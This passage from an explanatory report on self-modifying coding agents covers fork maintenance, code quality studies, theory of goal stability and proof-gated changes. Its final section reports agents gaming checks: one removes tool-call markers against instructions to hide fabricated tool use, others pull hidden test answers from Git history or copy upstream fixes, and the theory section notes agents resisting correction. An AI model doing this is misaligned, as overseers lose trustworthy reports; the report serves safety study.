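Companies already pay for this work. A survey in the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* found that the average organization maintains 86 private forks and spends about 60 hours on each per release cycle. The Linux Foundation puts the total cost at $258,000 per cycle, or $50 an hour. The foundation has a stake in the result because it promotes contributing to open-source projects, the usual alternative to a private fork. Most of these forks are presumably much larger than one person's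 screen layout.

### Is agent-written code harder to maintain?

Drift would be a problem even if the agent wrote perfect code. Whether its code is also harder to maintain than a person's is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from ordinary software projects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, merged pull requests per developer had roughly doubled. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures should have risen if the new code had been badly broken.

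However, they are weak measures of upkeep. He and colleagues say that they miss defects, incidents and maintainability. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data cannot show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. The study also ended ten months after the order to double output. In Shore's model the gains last for 19 months, so a company following his curve exactly would still have looked successful when the study ended.

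Each reviewer was already handling about twice as many pull requests as before, yet the share that got any human review had fallen from 89% to 68%. The share that got automated review had risen from about 19% to 84%. People at the company therefore know less about the code they will have to maintain. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

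More code also doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity* (Eastwood) reports the results of a study of over 100,000 developers on GitHub by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). Coding activity rose by up to 180% with AI tools, but the number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. The release figure excludes the most autonomous tools, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140% rise in coding activity from the other tools. On those numbers, each release involved about 1.8 times as much coding activity as before. If upkeep grows with the amount of code, a release now takes more work to maintain. But coding activity includes code that developers later delete or rewrite, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human steps such as review and testing, so the figure is only weak evidence that maintenance has increased.

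Measurements of the code itself are less favorable to AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) tracked open-source repositories before and after they adopted coding agents. Where the agent was the project's first AI tool, warnings from automated code checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%. The analysis adjusts for codebase size, so growth alone does not explain these increases.

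Complex code isn't necessarily harder to maintain. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which developers extended other people's programs by hand. Some of the programs had been written with an AI assistant, and the experiment found no clear difference in how efficiently developers could extend them. But programmers supervised those assistants, whereas a self-modifying agent may make dozens of edits that nobody reads.

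### What happens when agents build on their own edits

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends its own code through two to seven changes in the requirements. The agent never sees the tests and starts each stage without the earlier conversation, so it has to work from the code it left behind.

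One of its measures, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, and a function counts as complicated if it has more than 10. Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and five functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 100 in total, so erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%.

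That is close to the average of 68% for the agents' programs, compared with 34% for 473 open-source repositories. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and it grew about five times as fast as in the human repositories. In one run with Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches instead of writing one shared helper.

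Agents told to avoid such habits wrote cleaner code at first, but it generally kept getting worse at about the same rate. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved under one of the prompts. The instructions also raised costs by about 12%, and the agents passed slightly fewer stages in full. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of the stages. Newer models may well do better. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last, although later stages may also have been harder.

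None of this shows that untidy code causes an agent to fail. To test for such an effect, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the code the project's developers had written for the earlier changes and once from their own. The task, model and tests stayed the same, so the difference in results measures the effect of building on their own code.

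Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 such pairs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap averaged 4.0 points on the second change and 7.2 on the third. The table uses a stricter standard, which also requires the tests for all earlier changes to pass.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
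|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Nearly all of the drop in success rates came from old failures that the agent carried forward. Agents had not been asked to repair these failures and almost never did. The strict standard automatically counts an old failure against the agent, which accounts for part of the gap in the second row. But when old failures were present, agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. When the earlier tests all passed, the agent's own code was as good a starting point as the developers'. Pan and colleagues found no link between the size or complexity of an earlier change, or the number of other parts it affected, and the likelihood that the next task would fail.

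This is the best available evidence on how repeated agent edits affect maintenance, and it is more encouraging than *SlopCodeBench*. It suggests that an agent can work with ugly code as long as the code does what it should. But three changes is a short sequence, and half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, while the products Shah counted each have more than a million. The trouble Shore describes takes years to build up. The results also don't cover cases where a person has to read the code after the agent has failed to fix it.

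The practical lesson for someone whose agent edits its own harness is to save a test with every patch and reject any new patch that breaks an old test. The agents in the experiment couldn't do this because Pan and colleagues hid the tests.

### Can the agent do the upkeep?

If agents can work with their own code, they might also maintain it, and the old argument against forks would be much weaker. *Fork Everything* (wildpines.pages.dev, 2026) takes this position. Its writers used about 5% of OpenClaw, so they cut the program down to its basic loop and rebuilt it as roughly 5,000 lines of Python, which now run nine agents around the clock. They say that Claude handles the work that used to make forks too hard to maintain, such as copying over security fixes and adapting to changes. They think it does this well because it can read the whole program without having to read code they never use.

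The point about size is sensible, but the post gives no figures for hours spent, faults found or fixes missed. It dates from February 2026, too early for a record of long-term maintenance. Much of the code in a large harness also handles safety and recovery from errors, and users of a small core may not notice that this code is missing until they need it. The writers, for example, had to design their own permission system.

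Cohere's *Automating fork maintenance with AI agents* (2026) describes how the AI company maintains its private fork of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. Cohere says updating the fork to each new official release used to take weeks of intermittent work and now takes days. An agent first confirms that the tests pass on the old version. It then reapplies Cohere's changes to the new release, resolves any conflicts by looking at what the vLLM developers changed, and runs the tests again. If some fail, it tries a fix and reruns the tests until they pass or it needs a person's help.

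In Cohere's example, the private change was a single line that switched on a test for its speech-recognition model. The model passes the test if its word error rate is at most 11.92%. After the update, the model produced garbage, with an error rate of 100%. The agent traced the fault to a newer version of another library, which handled the start of the model's prompt differently, and its workaround brought the error rate back to about 12%.

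This is the strongest case for letting agents maintain forks, because the agent found a fault that caused no merge conflict. But it is a company's account of its own success, with one worked example and no failure rate. The agent also depended on a test that measured exactly the right thing, and Cohere acknowledges that an agent can't tell what is broken if a fork has few tests. The NanoClaw owner also had Claude Code, but the repairs took three days, partly because nothing checked whether all 20 tools were present.

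OpenAI has used agents to maintain a much larger codebase. *Harness engineering: leveraging Codex in an agent-first world* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. The team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up after the agent, which copied bad patterns as readily as good ones. They then wrote their standards into the repository as rules that a program could check, and had background agents look for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in less than a minute.

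So a team can hand much of the upkeep to an agent, at least for five months and when its engineers have designed the whole project around the agent. OpenAI sells Codex and has reason to stress the success, but Lopopolo also says that nobody there knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years. An individual user is unlikely to build the same checks for a few private patches.

### Keeping private changes small

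Most ways to reduce maintenance work involve keeping less private code that official updates can break. Shah suggests trying settings and prompts first, then skills, plugins or separate tool servers that the agent connects to, and forking only if these aren't enough. Pi's extensions follow the same idea. An extension can still break when the vendor changes how extensions load, as the NanoClaw tools did, but the vendor has more reason to keep a published interface stable than an internal function.

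If the agent must edit the core, it can put most of the new code in a separate file. After the failed merge, the NanoClaw owner moved the code that finds helper agents into its own file and connected it to the main program with two lines. Only those two lines could then have conflicted with the next official rewrite.

The location of an edit also affects how much testing it needs. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that drops in Qwen Code's quality most often followed changes to the code that connects to the model or manages its context, and that changes to extension code were usually harmless. These are correlations across one product's releases, but they give another reason to prefer an extension.

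Getting a change merged into the official project can remove the upkeep altogether. Zhu and colleagues found that projects merged 90% of the pull requests they received from active forks, yet the median fork had offered only about 7% of its commits. Among 5,000 rejected requests, only 17.3% involved any technical concern. More often, someone had already made the same change, the request broke the project's submission rules, or the maintainers didn't want the feature.

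A user shouldn't expect a 90% chance of acceptance for an agent-written patch, because developers choose which changes to offer and these forks were established projects with at least 100 commits of their own. The users who gain most from a private patch are those whose needs the vendor has declined to meet, and a vendor that rejected the request may also reject the code. These users might do better to offer a small extension point that lets them keep the feature outside the core.

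Users can stop maintaining a private patch once the official code makes it unnecessary. Cohere submitted its speech-recognition workaround to vLLM as a proper fix so that it could drop its own version once a release included it. The NanoClaw owner deleted 114 lines of private code after discovering that the new official design already gave each helper agent its own container.

Suppose the vendor in the layout example ships a compact layout after six months. If 1% of official changes touch the patch, the user has spent about 6.5 hours reconciling it and saved about 21 hours, so the patch was worthwhile and the user can now delete it. But if nobody notices the new feature, the user keeps spending an hour a month on a private copy of something the vendor now maintains.

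## Will an agent that can rewrite itself keep its goals?

After rewriting itself, an agent can pass its tests and be easy to maintain, yet work toward something its owner never wanted. Theorists studied this possibility well before anyone built a coding agent that edits its own harness. Each idealized agent in their work has a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and chooses actions it expects to make that number high. Whether such an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates a proposed change and how reliably it reasons.

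### Switching only after a proof

The Gödel machine is the strictest design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, and the other searches for replacement programs and for proofs that they are worth adopting. The machine hands control to a replacement only after proving this inequality:

*u*[ *s*(*t*₁) with switchbit = 1, *Env*(*t*₁) ] > *u*[ *s*(*t*₁) with switchbit = 0, *Env*(*t*₁) ]

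Here *s* is the content of the machine's memory, *Env* is the state of the outside world, *t*₁ is a moment just ahead, and switchbit is a single bit that starts the replacement when it is 1. The utility *u* is the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life, which ends at time *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

If switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of better replacements it might find later. Suppose the machine earns 10 points an hour and has 100 hours left. It finds a replacement that earns 11 but has no proof searcher, which rules out further changes. Switching now is worth 1,100 points. Suppose also that ten more hours of searching have an even chance of turning up a replacement that earns 13, and that the machine can switch to the first one if the search fails. Waiting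 is worth 10 × 10 + 90 × (0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 11) = 1,180 points, so the machine should wait even though the replacement beats its current program. Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is worth more than waiting for a different one.

Such a proof needs axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Schmidhuber lists six kinds. The last column of the table suggests what each kind would have to cover for a coding assistant.

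| Axioms | What they describe | For a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The processor and the servers that run the model |
| Rewards and costs | What each input is worth and what each computation costs | The value of a working feature, the price of a model call |
| Environment | How the world may respond to the machine's outputs | What users, websites and other programs do |
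| Uncertainty and strings | Probability, arithmetic and the handling of text | Standard mathematics |
| Initial state | The memory at the start, including the machine's own code | The harness and the model's weights |
| Utility | The overall goal | What the user ultimately wants |

The mathematics is in textbooks, and the initial state is a set of files. But nobody has axioms that describe how users and websites behave, or a formula for what a user wants. If an axiom were false, the machine could prove that a switch was useful and still do harm by making it.

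The machine also has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Such improvements will always exist, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Programmers adopt useful changes every day based on tests, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, so Schmidhuber is too quick to reply that people cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. Still, some proofs may be easy. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which would almost certainly save more time than it takes to install.

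The machine may replace any of its software, including the part that defines its goal. The goal is protected only because the machine judges each replacement by its present utility function. A machine rewarded for winning at chess could stop caring about chess only if it proved that doing so would win it more games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that agents that do not rely on proofs will also keep their utility functions if they change themselves only for a strict gain in expected utility.

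### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Schmidhuber's result assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those axioms. This is a problem for an agent building a successor that also relies on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called it the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. An agent tiles if it is willing to create a successor with the same key properties, which is willing to create another, and so on, like repeated tiles on a floor.

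Consider an agent that acts only after proving, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It could build a faster successor with the same system and the same rule. Write □*P* for "*T* contains a proof of *P*". The agent knows that the successor will take an action *b* only if □(*b* is safe). To approve the successor, it therefore needs to prove in *T*, for every action the successor might take, that

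□(*b* is safe) → *b* is safe

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system *T* proves □*P* → *P* (if *P* is provable in *T*, then *P* is true), then *T* also proves *P*. Let *T* be the agent's proof system and *P* be "deleting all the backups is safe". If the agent could prove in *T* that a proof of *P* guarantees its truth, *T* would also prove that deleting the backups is safe, whether or not it is. The same would hold for every other action, so an agent that could prove that its own proof system is reliable in general would approve anything. A consistent agent therefore has to reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

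The agent could avoid the trap by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but a successor is mainly useful for problems its builder has not worked through. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's principle that a satisfactory theory must let an agent trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict.

One partial solution is for an agent to use a stronger formal system than its successor does. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus an axiom that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom about *T*₁, and let *T*₃ add it about *T*₂. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, but the chain ends with *T*, so an agent that expects to modify itself indefinitely would eventually be unable to approve another successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this limit,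 though they considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

Some proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove certain favorable facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on this earlier result and shows that one class of cause-and-effect models meets the condition.

Other researchers replace proof with probability, since Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that is merely very confident. Demski and colleagues consider an agent that chooses its whole policy, meaning its response to every situation it might meet, in a single calculation. If the environment rewards only outward behavior, this agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself. The result is of little help in understanding trust between versions, because an agent that plans everything at the start never relies on a later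 version's judgment.

An agent that chooses its actions one at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other press is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2, so it may settle for red. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can rule out this kind of failure only by assumption, and they say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

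*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Limiting the length of proofs does not by itself remove the obstacle, because Löb's theorem has a version for bounded proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of *P* has to be than the proof of □*P* → *P*. Until this is known, nobody can say at what proof length the obstacle would affect a real agent.

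### What agents do when offered a new goal

Suppose that proof is not an issue and the agent can calculate expected utility perfectly. It could still end up with a different goal, depending on how it values the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways of calculating *Q*, the value of an action at time *t*:

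hedonistic: *Q* = E[ *u*ₜ₊₁ + *γV*(*π*) ], where *V* also uses the utility functions that later versions will have

ignorant: *Q* = E[ *u*ₜ + *γV*(*π*) ], where *V* uses *u*ₜ throughout

realistic: *Q* = E[ *u*ₜ + *γV*(*π*ₜ₊₁) ], where *V* uses *u*ₜ throughout

In these formulas, *u*ₜ is the agent's present utility function and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the one it will have after the action. *π* is the present policy, and *π*ₜ₊₁ is the policy that will control the agent next. *V* is the value of everything that follows, and the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

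Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step with its present goal. If it makes the change, it will have no reason to play well and will earn 0.1 per step as measured by its present goal. With *γ* = 0.9, a steady reward of *r* per step is worth *r* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*r*. The table counts rewards from the next step onward.

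| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Change |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so no function scores higher than one that always returns 1. The ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes it will go on playing as it does now. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may make its play worse by accident. Only the realistic agent predicts that its play will get worse and counts this as a loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy a realistic agent later switches to will be as good as its original policy, judged by its original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

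An agent that keeps its goal can still be unsafe. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason it refuses the chess command. A realistic agent that is meant to learn its goal over time will have a reason to stop learning. The theorem does not cover tampering with the inputs to the utility function. An agent that would never change its goal of winning might still alter the chess program so that it reports wins.

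### When the reasoning is slightly wrong

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action, which no real agent does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They define an *ε*-optimizer as an agent whose choices are worth at most *ε* less than the best available, counting all future reward with the usual discount. If it can modify itself, the most it can be losing by step *t* is

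min( *ε* / *γ*^(*t*−1), 1 / (1 − *γ*) )

The second term is the most that any agent can earn, so the loss can grow until nothing is left. With *γ* = 0.9 and *ε* = 0.01, the most any agent can earn is 10, and the worst case grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

The cause is discounting. A loss of 1.03 at step 45 counts for only 0.01 when discounted back to the start, so an agent with an error of 0.01 might accept a modification that leads to it. An agent that cannot modify itself chooses again at step 45, and its choice is again within 0.01 of the best. The self-modified agent loses this protection because its new policy need not be nearly optimal. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With *γ* = 0.99 and the same *ε*, the worst case reaches a total loss at step 918.

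Other flaws are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also examine agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too much impatience. These agents lose value, but the limit on the loss does not grow with time and is the same as for agents that cannot modify themselves. With *γ* = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.2 for a wrong utility function and about 1.65 for wrong beliefs. Such an agent sees no benefit in making itself worse by its own standards, so its initial error does not grow.

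These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that neither its rewards nor its beliefs depend directly on the changes, that it discounts the future exponentially, and that nobody can correct it. The last assumption matters most for software, because an owner who notices a decline can restore an earlier version. The result is a good reason to keep checking an agent after each change, since a small error can grow, but it doesn't show how quickly a real agent would drift.

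### What Rice's theorem rules out

If an agent cannot be relied on to judge its own changes, an automated gate might accept or reject them instead. Rice's theorem limits what such a gate can achieve. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can always finish with the right answer for every program. For example, a procedure can check whether a harness contains a particular command, but none can determine for every possible harness whether it will ever send a private file to a stranger.

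In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate (a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes to an agent) can always reach a decision and accept every real improvement and nothing else. In their example, an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. A proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and runs it on its own code. The replacement outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate either accepts a change that is no improvement or rejects one that is. They show that the result also holds for a gate that uses chance and may be wrong up to a third of the time, and for a search that only has to find one improvement among the proposals.

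*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can determine, for every safe program, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. The paper adds that this does not make self-modifying systems unsafe, a distinction that people debating a ban can easily miss.

A gate can correctly answer a narrower question, which is whether a proposal scores higher on a given set of tests. Moser and colleagues show that running every test settles this if the list of proposals is finite and each test has a time limit. But a test score can rise while the real quality falls, and they construct a series of updates in which this happens at every step. For example, suppose an assistant that people use all day is tested for only ten minutes. The gate would accept every new version that did better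 in the first ten minutes, even if each one did worse in the hours that follow.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program but does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. (In logic, a Π₁ statement claims that something holds in every case, such as at every step of a program's run, and a Σ₁ statement claims that something exists, such as a proof.) A gate could therefore reject every change that arrives without a proof of safety. The proposer would do the hard work of finding the proof, and checking it would be mechanical, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule.

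Such a gate accepts no change that violates the proved property, as long as the checker works and the axioms are true. It also rejects some good changes, including safe programs that can't be proved safe in the chosen system. This is often a reasonable tradeoff for an agent with access to private files.

### Proofs about code and about models

Proof-checked changes used to be impractical mainly because proofs about software took experts so long to write. Teams had verified a compiler and the core of an operating system by 2009, but few products were worth the effort. AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, including OpenAI's recent proofs in mathematics. This should greatly reduce the work of verification, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely.

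Many properties of a harness can be stated this way. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a harness from Amazon written in Lean 4, a language in which people can write programs and also prove things about them. If a change breaks a proved property, the program does not build. Agents can extend the harness with small programs of their own, and each program has to declare which permissions it needs. Eisenach and colleagues also list what each guarantee leaves unproved:

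| What they proved | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | The proof covers the text of the path, and the harness checks file links when it runs |
| An agent starts with no more authority than its parent agent | Later grants of authority follow a weaker limit |
| A program that an agent adds uses only approved operations | It covers only operations that the program names directly, and it trusts Lean's translation step |
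| The harness can undo an edit recorded in its journal | It assumes that the Git version-control system returns the data it stored |

These guarantees are useful for an agent that changes its own tools, and they hold whatever text the model produces. Eisenach and colleagues note that an injected instruction can change the model's requests but not its permissions. The proofs establish limits on the agent's powers but nothing about its goals, so an agent with permission to edit a folder of reports can still fill it with false ones.

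Nobody has a comparable proof that a language model will be honest or will pursue what its user wants. The weights are known numbers, so in principle a mathematician could state theorems about the model's outputs. But a theorem about honesty would need "honest" defined as a formula over all possible conversations, and nobody has that definition. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* makes an adequate definition one of its conditions for any proof of safety. With a poor definition, the theorem could be true and the agent still dangerous. Better theorem-proving does not solve this problem, though it may reveal sooner that a definition permits something absurd.

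A proof of a theorem can easily be confused with a proof that a rewrite improves the agent. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite the code they use to prove theorems, while a Lean checker they cannot alter decides which theorems count as solved. An agent can therefore raise its score only with valid proofs. Those proofs certify the theorems, but no proof shows that a rewrite is an improvement. The new agent code has to pass only basic tests that it runs and returns results in the right form.

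### How closely real agents match the theory

An agent that edits its harness around a fixed model has no identifiable utility function. Whatever goals it has come from the model's weights together with the prompts, tools and rules in the harness. An edit can therefore change what the agent works toward without changing anything labeled as a goal. In the paper-review runs described earlier, for example, edits to the reviewing prompt turned a harsh reviewer into a lenient one.

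Even so, the comparison by Everitt and colleagues applies fairly well to the process that selects the edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its tests fixed, so it scores each changed agent by the old standard, as a realistic agent does, but no agent has to predict the effects of its edits. If each agent could edit the tests used to score it, the search would be hedonistic. A personal assistant that edits its own code without tests is closest to the ignorant agent, since nothing in the process checks how an edit will affect later decisions. The match is imperfect because a set of coding tests is a much poorer statement of what people want than the theory's utility function.

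The result of Tětek and colleagues also applies in part. Language models make mistakes when they choose edits, and an edit can affect many later choices. But nobody has shown that these mistakes stay within a fixed *ε*, and tests and rollback provide correction that their theoretical model leaves out.

The Löbian obstacle has the least bearing on current systems. It arises for agents that demand proof before they trust a successor, and today's agents accept changes based on tests. Keeping the model fixed also helps. A commenter on Demski's Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests working on systems with a "fixed meta level", a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes more capable, because it might be easier to show that such systems have desirable properties. An agent that rewrites its harness but can't change its weights or its evaluator is a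 modest example. This no longer holds if the agent can switch to another model or rewrite the weights, as the 27-billion-weight model in the earlier experiment did, because the part that judges the next change would then be changing too.

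## What has gone wrong when agents rewrote themselves?

An agent can keep its goal and still tamper with the evidence people use to measure its success. This happened in an early experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), whose developers wanted agents to make fewer false reports of using tools. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed such reports. In later experiments, an agent found the answers to its own tests, another replaced the model it ran on, and several refused fewer harmful requests after changes meant to make them better at their jobs. All these cases come from research, and in several the researchers tried to provoke the failure, so the cases cannot show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

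### Removing the evidence

In the DGM case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote an imitation of a tool call instead of requesting a real one when the prompt contained many earlier tool calls and their results. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the model wrote that it had run six tests on a change to Django and all had passed, but the harness had run nothing. Sakana AI, which developed DGM with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, adds in its post *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these false logs stayed in the prompt. The agent later treated its changes as tested.

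Zhang and colleagues then ran DGM with a new objective of reducing these fabrications. The agents could edit their own harness, including the code that records tool calls. That code put special markers in the record whenever a tool actually ran. A model imitating the record would copy these too, so a scoring program searched the model's own text for the markers.

An agent could earn up to 2 points on each of three SWE-bench tasks. It earned one point if it made no fabricated calls, and a second if it also used real tools every time the harness called the model. An agent that never fabricated a call but missed the second point on one task would average (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 1.67.

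The run lasted 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the scoring. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use, and the harness then deleted imitation tool calls from the output when no tool had run. This is only a partial fix, because deleting a false test report does not run the test. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. One replaced the markers with a record in a different format, despite instructions not to change them. The agent then had no markers to copy, so the scoring program reported no fabrications, but the underlying problem remained.

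The developers noticed the cheating because DGM's archive keeps a human-readable record of every change. Sakana AI says this made the cheating easy to detect, but that preventing such cheating needs more work.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents during self-modification. This seems to have helped, because objective hacking was more frequent when they left the functions visible. But an agent could still defeat the scoring program, without seeing or changing it, by changing the record the program relied on.

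The case does not show that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in its new code describes the change as recording tool calls in a structured format, a routine kind of tidying. An edit that broke the check by accident would have received the same score, so the search would have favored it equally. Still, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, and hacking was more frequent when the scoring code was visible, which suggests that some edits were aimed at the score. Sakana AI reports that agents removed the markers "in some cases", but neither account gives a rate, and the experiment used three tasks and a model from 2024.

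### Answers left in the test container

Hyperagents keeps its evaluator out of the agents' reach, but its coding tests had a simpler fault. The security researchers Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno found it while preparing the experiments in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*.

For each Polyglot task, the agent received a repository whose visible files were an unfinished program and its documentation. The hidden tests and a correct solution remained in the repository's Git history, where ordinary commands could retrieve them. The agent was rewarded for passing those tests, and it could get them without editing its own code. Roesner and Kohno saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing this in the logs of some preliminary runs. They found the same flaw in the original DGM, fixed both systems for their own experiments, and reported the flaw to the developers of Hyperagents, who confirmed it and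 the proposed fix.

The leak may not have inflated the published coding scores. They came from o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Roesner and Kohno think these older models may not have exploited it. The final scores of around 30% also suggest this, because an agent that routinely copied correct solutions would have scored far higher. Occasional copying is harder to rule out, but the Hyperagents developers have released their experiment logs, so anyone can search them for commands that read the history.

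With a stronger model, the same flaw could make the scores almost meaningless. Suppose a seed agent solves 40% of the tasks without looking at a project's history. An edit then tells it to study the history before starting work, and the changed agent copies the answers to half of the 60% it could not otherwise solve. Its score rises to 70%. The search would count this as a 30-point improvement and build further agents on it, although the agent is no better at programming.

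Held-out tasks prepared in the same way would not expose the problem, because copying would work on them too. Anyone comparing a newer model's Polyglot score with DGM's should therefore check whether the test containers still included the history.

Even with this leak closed, an agent can still find some answers elsewhere. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Pro in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an open-source library catalog. The agent downloaded the project's public repository, found the commit that had added the feature, and copied the relevant files. It broke no explicit rule, and it was not modifying itself. *Hyperagents* ran its agents without general internet access, which would prevent the download but not a search of the local history.

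*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists further weaknesses in coding benchmarks. Some agents have searched the internet for answers or installed a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. On SWE-bench, a submitted change can include a file that overwrites the reported test results. A score can therefore be false even if the scoring code stays unchanged, because the agent may be able to alter what that code reads or find the answers elsewhere.

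### Tests and tools from outsiders

Even if an agent cannot tamper with its tests, an outsider might. Roesner and Kohno found that tests supplied by an attacker could lead self-modifying agents to adopt an insecure coding habit. The agents then followed the habit on ordinary tasks and often kept it after later improvement on clean tests. The attack did not work with every model or every kind of flaw, and DGM adopted the habit only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts.

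Agents can also take in harmful code directly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. They then had six models turn the projects into tools for an agent. The highest refusal rate was 7.3%, and two models refused only one sample each.

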